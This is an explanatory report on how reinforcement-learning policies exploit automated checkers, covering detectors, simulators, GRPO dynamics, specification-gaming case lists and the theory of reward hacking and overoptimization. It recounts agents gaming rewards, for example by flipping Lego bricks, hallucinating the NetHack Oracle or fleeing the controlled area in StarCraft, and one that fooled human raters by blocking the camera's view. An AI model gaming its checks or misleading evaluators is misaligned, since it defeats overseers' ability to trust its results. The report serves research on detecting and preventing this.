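# How trained AI systems exploit automated checkers outside code and mathematics

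## What an automated checker measures and how it errs

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In many training runs, a computer program computes the reward. The program may detect objects in a picture, read the text in an image, run a simulated robot or check a piece of writing against a list of rules. Such a program is cheap, fast and consistent, but it measures something slightly different from what its designers want.

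Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds whatever objects a text names. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used it to score two generated pictures for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors". People had judged one picture sound, and the other had visible deformities. Both scored 1.0, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of 202 such pairs. The detector was working correctly, since its score measures whether the requested objects appear in the picture, and a deformed bird still counts.

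A *checker* is a program that scores an output automatically; researchers often call it a verifier. The *policy* is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that produces outputs or actions. The *intended outcome* is what the designers want, in this case a believable picture of a bird above a pair of scissors, as opposed to what the checker measures. An *exploit* is an output or behaviour that the checker scores highly even though it does not achieve the intended outcome. The deformed picture is an exploit, even though nobody made it to deceive. A *false acceptance* is when a checker accepts an output that does not achieve the intended outcome, and a *false rejection* is when it rejects one that does. *Reward hacking* is training that raises the measured reward while the intended outcome stagnates or worsens, though theorists have stricter definitions.

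Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a general reason to expect exploits. People want many features in an output, but a score is a single number, so any checker gives many different outputs the same score. Such a tie removes the pressure against deformed birds but doesn't by itself push a policy towards them. The policy may still come to produce them if they are easier to make.

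### Five sources of error

Checkers fall into five kinds according to where their errors come from. The simplest apply *rules on text or structure*, such as requiring an answer to stay under 200 words, contain a certain heading, or be valid JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data. A rule runs exactly as written, so its errors come from bugs or from a mismatch between what its author wrote and what they meant. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists typical bugs in checkers of tool calls, the structured requests by which a language model operates other software. A checker may confirm that the required fields exist but ignore their values, extract a valid request from a longer text and ignore the rest, or silently keep one value when the same field occurs twice.

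*Comparison with a reference answer* depends on a second text, which can be wrong or too narrow. A string-matching program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. These checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based matchers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers, presumably because a fact can be worded in many ways.

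*Learned perception* covers object detectors, image classifiers and programs for optical character recognition (OCR), which read text in images. Such a checker learns its rule from labelled examples, and its errors come from what the examples left out. Training a detector to find birds, for instance, does not train it to give malformed birds lower scores. Language models that grade answers have the same weakness, sometimes in a cruder form. Gupta and Joshi cite model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

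A *simulator* computes what would happen if someone carried out an action or built a design, such as whether a robot with a certain gait would stay upright. Its equations are explicit, and its errors come from approximation. It advances time in discrete steps and uses a simplified formula for contact between bodies, so simulated objects may gain energy without any physical source in configurations the programmers never tried.

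*Learned predictors of physical quantities* estimate a number that would otherwise need a laboratory or a long calculation, such as how tightly a candidate drug binds to a protein. The estimate has the same units as a measurement, but its errors are those of a statistical fit. It may be excellent for inputs close to the predictor's training data. However, a policy in training is rewarded for the highest estimates wherever they occur, and Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation drives outputs into regions that a learned evaluator's training data hardly covered.

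The 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, which reviews AI systems that do scientific work, ranks learned checkers below executable and physical ones because a checker that is itself a model can be gamed. This is a sensible default, though hand-written rules and simulators can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends towards false acceptance or false rejection depends on what it tests and who built it, so the kind of checker alone does not determine this. For example, rules that test a stand-in for the intended property tend towards false acceptance, whereas one learned reward model for mathematics wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

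### From scores to changed behaviour

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training in which a program computes the reward for each output. Lambert (2025) recalls in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLVR's inventors first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The name they chose fits better, because a checking function can score tasks that have no single true answer. In each training cycle, the model samples several answers to each of many prompts, the program scores them, and a training step makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The same prompts are often reused hundreds of times.

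A common method for the training step is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, 64 of them in that paper, and each output *i* receives a score *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

The result, *A*ᵢ, is the output's advantage, and it applies to every token (word or word fragment) in the output. Training makes those tokens more likely in the same context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

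If a pass-or-fail checker accepts two of eight outputs, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If it accepts exactly one output in a group of 64, that output has an advantage of nearly 8. This large advantage is useful when the accepted output is a correct solution to a hard problem, but it reinforces an exploit just as strongly. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including outputs it accepts wrongly.

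In *DeepSeekMath*, a learned model supplied the scores. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced it with rules that rewarded a correct answer and a prescribed format, explaining that learned reward models had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. Rewards computed by a program have since been considered hard to game. This view has some basis when the program checks for an exact match with a reliable answer key, but it does not automatically hold when the program runs an object detector.

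GRPO as first published also includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04. The penalty discourages exploits that the starting model would almost never produce, but it discourages unfamiliar good outputs just as much, because the formula has no term for whether a change is an improvement. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty as training runs grew longer and rewards became less prone to over-optimisation.

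None of these steps requires access to the checker's code. The update needs the policy's own probabilities, which the training software already has, and one score per output. Ray tested a search over a fixed stock of answer templates, guided only by the verdicts of a deliberately buggy tool-call checker. It found an exploit within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials. The stock must have contained many exploits, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a search would find them in checkers in actual use, but the mechanism is the same. The policy doesn't need to intend to cheat, because an exploit only has to turn up once by chance and score well.

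### When a small error rate matters

Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs are right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 outputs, 200 are right and 9,800 are wrong. The checker accepts 190 right outputs and 98 wrong ones. So 98 of the 288 rewarded outputs, about a third, are wrong, even though the checker classified 98.9% of all outputs correctly.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the term "hacked share" for the fraction of rewarded answers that are wrong. This share rises steeply as tasks get harder. With the same checker, it is 4% when the policy is right 20% of the time and 84% when the policy is right 0.2% of the time. A checker can therefore do very well on a test set of easy tasks and still reward mostly wrong answers on hard ones, which are usually the reason for the training.

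What the policy learns from that third is a further matter, and here the pattern of the errors counts for more than their number. Suppose the 1% falls at random. Then any particular sort of wrong output earns a reward one time in a hundred, a right output earns it 95 times in a hundred, and training favours right outputs. Gupta and Joshi give the size of the damage: random errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the two error rates, here 1 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.94. (That is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group average; dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.)

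Now suppose the accepted wrong outputs all share some feature, and the checker passes every output with that feature. The overall rate of false acceptance is still 1%. But a system is now more likely to pass by producing the feature, which works every time, than by giving a right output, which works only 95% of the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic because they depend on properties of the prompt and output. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, true performance could collapse completely even when false acceptances were very rare at the start.

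The reward curve does not reveal this. Training maximises the probability that the checker accepts an output, and that probability is the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that, with the checker fixed, the entire training record, including prompts, outputs, scores and gradients, has the same statistical distribution in both cases. Logging more data from the same checker therefore cannot expose an exploit. Finding one takes outside information, usually from an *independent judge* that scores outputs but gives no reward in training. The judge may be a person, a stronger model or a more resource-intensive measurement.

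### Neighbouring cases and kinds of evidence

The most familiar automated checkers are unit tests for computer code and answer matching in mathematics. Both are outside the scope of this report and have their own literature. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits mathematical answer checkers category by category, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures how often a deployed suite of code tests accepts wrong programs, and most of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed use mathematical tasks. Code and mathematics checkers are also unusual. When a mathematical problem has one definite answer, the checker measures something very close to the intended outcome, and many of its errors concern notation. A coding system can sometimes overwrite the tests that score it. A checker for a picture, a molecule or a letter of complaint measures a proxy for the intended outcome, and the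 two would still differ even if the checker had no bugs.

Human raters err differently from automated checkers. An output can win them over with flattery or an authoritative tone because their attention and knowledge are limited, but they also disagree with each other, get suspicious and change their minds. A fixed program applies the same function every time, so an exploit that works once keeps working until somebody changes the program.

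Researchers have learned about exploits in several ways that support different conclusions, and the sections below are divided accordingly. The first covers collected case reports, which show that many kinds of exploits happen but not how often, because people write up striking failures and leave out uneventful runs. Theoretical results apply to every checker that meets their assumptions, but a given detector or simulator may not meet them. Attacks on fixed checkers prove that those checkers can be exploited, but the attacker may have had time or access that a model lacks in training. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, while a policy's outputs shift as it learns, so rates measured beforehand may be too low.

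Records of training runs bear more directly on the question than deliberate attacks do, because the policy found the exploit without an attacker's help. But they are of little use without a measure independent of the reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and a plot of the reward alone would have looked like progress. Tests of released models show which habits remain in finished systems, but usually not what reward, if any, produced them.

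To establish a cause, researchers need a task whose true score they can compute and a checker whose faults they have chosen. The experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) start from an exact reward and degrade it in seven ways, each corrupting one stage of the scoring, so a difference in outcome can be traced to a known fault. The drawback is that the task is artificial. There is also little evidence on how well repairs work. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models.

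## Lists of specification gaming and the simulator exploits in them

For decades, researchers passed on stories about exploits by word of mouth. Many came from *evolutionary computation*, in which a program scores a population of candidate designs with a checker called a fitness function, then makes the next generation from randomly altered copies of the best scorers.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected some of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors became co-authors, so several accounts are first-hand, including those of the experiments by Robert Feldt and Karl Sims described below.

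In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged this collection with lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others into one public spreadsheet. It began with about 30 entries, and anyone could submit more through a form. Two years later, *Specification gaming*, an essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) on DeepMind's website, put the number at around 60. It defines specification gaming as behaviour which "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification includes the reward, any extra rewards for partial progress and the training environment, so a bug in a simulator is also a fault in the specification. On this view, the fault is in how people set the task and the learning algorithm works as it should, so a policy that finds a loophole is even a good sign if the aim is only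 to test the algorithm.

The list has hardly grown since. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, only one with a source later than 2019. That entry, from 2021, concerns a simulated running animal whose reward for forward speed ended in a numerical overflow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both Krakovna and Lehman, is a sequel to the 2018 collection. It contains 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, and the team has opened a repository for more. Some of the 26 are welcome surprises rather than exploits, such as new strategies in Go and poker.

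Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into those that use a flaw in the reward and those that use a flaw in the environment, but call the boundary fuzzy. Sorting exploits more finely, by the part that failed, is more useful to someone building a checker, though some cases still fit two categories.

### Numbers that overflow and steps that are too long

In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to write control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums as the aircraft slows. Feldt wanted a fast, smooth stop. A simulator calculated the forces during each landing, and a program scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

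Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. A computer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a number, and a value too large for that space can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 65,535 back to 0. The winning programs produced a force so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no stress, which gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been a disaster.

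Below the overflow limit, the score correctly worsened as force increased, so tests with ordinary landings would not have revealed the error. It appeared only at extreme forces that no sensible engineer would have tried, and the search reached them because nothing restricted it to sensible designs.

Sims ran into a subtler numerical error in 1994. He was evolving virtual animals made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. His simulator used Euler's method, which takes the current speed and acceleration of each part, assumes that they stay constant for a short step Δ*t*, and updates the part's speed and position accordingly. The assumption is slightly wrong whenever the motion changes within the step. In the textbook case of a mass on a spring that oscillates with angular frequency ω, each step multiplies the energy by

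1 + (ωΔ*t*)²

Real springs do not gain energy this way. With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a mass that swings once every six seconds gains about 1% in energy per simulated second, which is easy to overlook. A mass that swings three times a second has more than thirty times its starting energy after one simulated second.

Sims's creatures were more complicated than a mass on a spring, but fast motion helped them for the same reason. According to Lehman and colleagues, Euler's method worked well for typical motion, but its errors built up when parts moved faster. Sims wanted the creatures to swim, but some twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the simulated water at impossible speeds.

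A later simulator for soft robots, by Nick Cheney and colleagues, saved computing time by basing its time step on the number of cells in a creature's body, with finer steps for bigger bodies. Evolution shrank the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps longer and the simulation less accurate. The lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the program pushed them out with a corrective force. This gave the creatures free energy, and they vibrated across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step. If a checker's accuracy depends on the output it is scoring, training can favour outputs that make it less accurate.

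### Physics that the simulator leaves out

A program can also do its arithmetic correctly but use incomplete equations. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. They scored each arrangement with an established model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search found a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

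Lehman and colleagues describe the energy model as "well-vetted". It presumably worked for arrangements that occur in nature, where two atoms never share a position and so no rule against it is needed.

Baker and colleagues describe several gaps of this kind in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned rewards for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, and neither team earned anything for handling objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in.

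The seekers then began to "surf," climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the hiders' shelter. Agents in this simulator move by applying a force to themselves, and as Dharna and colleagues recount, the force worked even when the agent was not touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore hold on to it and move itself and the box across the floor. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

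The score in this project correctly measured whether hiders were hidden, and the fault was in the simulated world. An earlier version of the environment had no outer boundary, so hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far out. Because this repair changed both the environment and the reward, the two are hard to separate.

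Surfing was less clearly a failure. Baker and colleagues were studying how competition produces new strategies, and they describe surfing as the next step after the ramps. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to tell unwanted solutions from welcome ones, such as Move 37, an unorthodox Go move by the program AlphaGo. The difference depends on what the designers intended. That intention is clear for an aircraft brake, but for a hide-and-seek game in a research laboratory it may not be settled until someone sees the result.

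Krakovna and colleagues argue that flaws of this kind matter outside simulations, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They call the underlying problem a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers assumed something without noticing. They compare a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground with a traffic system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. The lists also contain exploits on physical hardware, which are better evidence than this analogy.

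### A measured quantity in place of the goal

Some exploits would work even in a perfect simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe how Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move over land. He scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. If a tower ten metres high topples about its base, its centre moves five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the trial. A tower twice as high scores twice as much, without any muscles or control. Some creatures added a somersault at the end to get a little further.

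The simulator modeled falling correctly, but the measure was flawed because a creature's starting height gave it energy it hadn't produced by moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve jumping shows how difficult it can be to find a better measure. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it also produced some motionless towers whose centre of gravity was already high. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Under this rule, the creatures evolved into a long thin pole with a heavy head. At the start of a trial, the creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot,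 its lowest block, high into the air. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, which could be mistaken for much better jumping from the numbers alone.

A robotics case from two decades after Sims has the same structure. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues explain it, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick. That face is at height zero when the brick lies upright on the table and one brick higher when it sits on the blue brick, but it is also about one brick high when the red brick lies upside down on the table. Turning a brick over is much easier than grasping, lifting and placing it, and the policy learned to turn it over.

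To rule out flipping the red brick, the reward would also have to require that the brick's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. Krakovna and colleagues observe that it is easy to miss one such condition. Popov and colleagues also report policies that reliably grasp and stack the bricks in simulation, but the lists mention only the flip.

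Sims, Krcah and Popov's team each chose a quantity that rises when a creature or arm does the right thing, but they needed one that rises *only* then. This is a much stronger condition because it requires that no other behaviour the policy might try raises the quantity.

### What the sensor does not register

Even a well-chosen measure may depend on an instrument with a blind spot. The simplest example in *Specification Gaming Examples* is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner trained it to move fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. In another entry, a simulated robot had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. A bug kept the sensor switched on after contact ended if the robot had pressed an object against it in a precise way, and the policy learned to do that instead of stacking.

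In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a physical board of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency, to see what evolution would produce. The score rewarded any measurable signal, and gave more for one that was steady and close to the target frequency. One circuit earned nearly full marks, but an oscilloscope showed rapid fluctuations in frequency that the score had missed. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified emissions from nearby computers instead of oscillating itself.

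The checker sampled the output for two milliseconds, or only 50 cycles at the target frequency. Some of the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The apparatus was physical, so the exploit did not depend on a law of nature missing from a simulation. Real-world measurements can also be exploited if they cover too little of what matters.

Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a case from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The reward program checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player's on the screen. By this measure, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task at which earlier methods had often failed. Recordings of its play showed that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called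 a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which causes hallucinations. Every monster then changes its appearance at random each turn, and eventually a nearby one looks like the Oracle.

Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this exploit. Klissarov's team suspected that theirs did because it explored more widely, with an extra reward based on a language model's estimates of progress in the game. That would fit the prediction in Krakovna and colleagues' essay that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole where a weaker one comes closer to the intended solution. But the team's explanation is a guess about a single case, and the team reports no test that varied the strength of the search.

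The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is among the most famous entries, but it is not evidence that a policy can exploit an automated checker. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes how people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one "in which better things happen". A program learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. In the grasping task, people watched from a single camera angle, and the policy learned to fool them by holding the hand between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be gripping it. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem. The policy moved into a blind spot, as the vacuum cleaner's did, but here the people made the mistake and the program learned it from them.

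### What the lists can support

The cases show that exploits happen, and in very different ways. Dozens of loopholes in the work of experienced researchers are harder to dismiss as carelessness than a single one, even though each looks obvious afterwards. Some of these researchers, like Krcah, closed one loophole and soon ran into another.

Similar exploits recur in these lists years apart. Sims's evolved creatures scored well by falling over in 1994, and so did a reinforcement learning agent in 2018 that could modify its own body and grew extremely long legs. Overflow exploits appeared with Feldt's brakes in 1997 and the running animal in 2021. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolved six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved without using its feet, and a simulated humanoid, trained years later by reinforcement learning, that slid along on its hips. They conclude that exploits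 are not specific to one kind of optimisation algorithm. These cases support that conclusion, since the algorithms differed and the loopholes were alike, and they suggest looking for the cause in the checker and the simulator.

Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the fitness function and the researcher's intention is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI". Both statements about frequency may be true, but collections that leave out uneventful runs cannot confirm them.

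The list's length is a poor measure of how often exploits occur. The list doubled between 2018 and 2020 but had gained almost nothing more by 2024, even though reinforcement learning spread to language models in that time. People probably stopped submitting exploits that were still occurring.

The selection also favours exploits that are easy to recognise. Lehman and colleagues chose about a third of the stories they received, for a collection meant to surprise. Before anyone could submit a story, somebody had to notice that something was wrong, usually by watching. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about agents learning to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and his team thought that training was going well until they looked at the behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then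 took over and won the battles for them. Anyone can see this problem in a video, but a gait that gains 3% in speed from an integration error looks like a good gait and would probably never reach a list.

The entries also differ in reliability. Sims and Feldt vouch for their own stories, but some twenty years later. The vacuum cleaner story comes from a tweet, and a comment on a web forum is the source for an evolved image classifier that supposedly inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. One entry, about a key that reappears in the game Montezuma's Revenge, includes a note that this may be an intended feature. Details also change in retelling. In Krakovna and colleagues' essay, the Lego reward is for the height of the brick's bottom face, while in the spreadsheet it is for raising that face above a certain height.

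The collections also overlap, so their entry counts cannot simply be added together. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy trace back to Lehman and colleagues, and at least six more reappear in the 2026 sequel, including the hide-and-seek agents, the radio and the robot hand.

The lists cover a narrow range of checkers, which is their most serious limitation for current training methods. By a rough count, about a third of the 62 entries involve simulated physics and more than a third involve games. A few involve learned components, such as an agent whose movements stopped monsters from shooting fireballs in a neural network's imitation of a video game. Only one entry is about a language model, which produced obscene text after a programming error reversed the sign of its reward. None involves an object detector or a program that reads text in images. Hand-written simulators are therefore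 the checkers with the best-described failures, and most of those descriptions predate RLVR.

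## What theory says about optimising an imperfect checker

Theorists use mathematics to study whether more careful designers could have ruled out exploits, a question that case reports cannot settle. They represent the intended outcome by a second score, the *true reward*, which ranks policies as the designers would but is not available in training. The checker's score is a *proxy* for it. Theorists then ask when raising the proxy lowers the true reward, and how fast.

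### Proxies that no change of policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If *J*₁ is a policy's average true reward and *J*₂ its average proxy score, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

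In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table compares two checkers that each overlook part of the house.

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Score for attic only | Score for attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic on half of the days, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

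The attic-only checker is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its score from 0 to 1 and halves the true reward. The two-room checker is safe if the robot must follow a fixed plan, since no switch between fixed plans raises the score and lowers the true reward. It is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, if the robot switches from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic on a random half of days and nothing on the rest, the two-room score rises from 0 to 0.5 and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

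Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random. They prove that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable over this set only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The proof is short if policies can pick a plan at random at the start. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither the proxy nor the true reward gives all policies the same score. Then one policy is best on both scores and another is worst on both. Choosing randomly between these two can achieve any score in between, depending on the probability of choosing the best one. For any third policy, one probability matches its true reward and one matches its proxy score. If these probabilities differ, using a probability halfway between them beats the third policy on one score and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable,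 which contradicts the assumption. The two probabilities must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both scores rank all policies identically. The general result still holds if one considers only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

The opposite is true for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed plans. If at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, though it may be hard to find. One point per room is an unhackable score if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same score fails, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

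The negative result applies to language models and image generators because they give every output some probability. If a pass-or-fail checker wrongly accepts even one output, a policy that always produces that output outscores an honest policy that passes 90% of the time.

This also shows how strict the definition is, since it counts a loss of any size and ignores whether training would ever make the switch. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem rules out a perfectly safe proxy, but the danger of a particular proxy depends on which policies training reaches.

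### How a rare exploit spreads

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a policy's outputs is an exploit that scores 1.0, and that honest work averages 0.2. Each step multiplies the probability of each strategy by exp(average reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of the exploit against honest work grow by a factor of *e*^0.8, or 2.23, at every step. The number of steps to parity is

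ln(999) / (1.0 − 0.2) ≈ 8.6

The exploit makes up 1% of outputs after three steps, 11% after six, 57% after nine and 94% after twelve. Rarity gives little protection under this rule, because an exploit that starts at one in a million outputs needs only twice as many steps, about 17.

Real training steps are usually much smaller. If each one multiplies probabilities by exp(0.01 × reward), parity takes a hundred times as long. GRPO also treats rare outputs differently. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a law for GRPO in which types of output that score above the average become more common and the others become rarer, as in natural selection. But an update only strengthens outputs that the policy has just sampled, so an exploit that the starting policy never produces cannot spread, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only 6% of groups of 64. By the paper's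 formula, making an exploit a thousand times rarer multiplies the time to parity by about 32 instead of 2.

The calculation also assumes that honest work keeps averaging 0.2. If the checker passes a fifth of honest attempts, training reinforces those as strongly as the exploit. If the policy learns what made them succeed, the honest average rises and the exploit's advantage shrinks. Once honest work averages 0.9, the exploit's odds grow by 11% per step instead of 123%.

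Egashira and colleagues observed both outcomes of this race between honest learning and the exploit. They trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. The models started at a true score of about 0.2 and could reach 0.9 with a sound checker. Performance collapsed when the phrase tended to accompany wrong answers and was common from the start. When such a phrase was rare at the start, it became even rarer, because the models' arithmetic improved before the exploit could spread. The growth calculation therefore applies to tasks where honest work improves slowly, which is where exploits are most dangerous to developers. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a full theory of exploitable errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field.

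### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes over the course of optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a learned reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded the large one's score as the true reward.

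They measured optimisation pressure by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines the later loss. The true reward peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-*n* sampling, where the policy stays the same and the checker picks the best of *n* outputs, the curve was *d*(α − β*d*). The team chose this form from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

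Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance. This counts against the suggestion by Krakovna and colleagues that stronger systems find more loopholes, although the team compared only two policy sizes.

Random error alone cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose a score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then favours lucky errors as much as quality, so the true reward still rises, but only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping.

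Later work supports the hump shape more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in *d* fits about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far it is worth going. In their theory, the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

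√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *K* is the KL divergence and *M* the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation brings no more true reward. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. It implies that extra data helps very slowly. Doubling the attainable gain requires a fourfold increase in log *M*, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

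All these curves come from learned judges of text, with another model's verdict used as the true reward. A hand-written rule or a simulator isn't trained on comparisons, so *M* has no counterpart there. The curve also ends differently with a pass-or-fail checker. Once the checker accepts every output, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce, whereas in the formula of Gao and colleagues the true reward falls without limit.

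### When a KL penalty fails

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping. At a given distance from the initial model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty.

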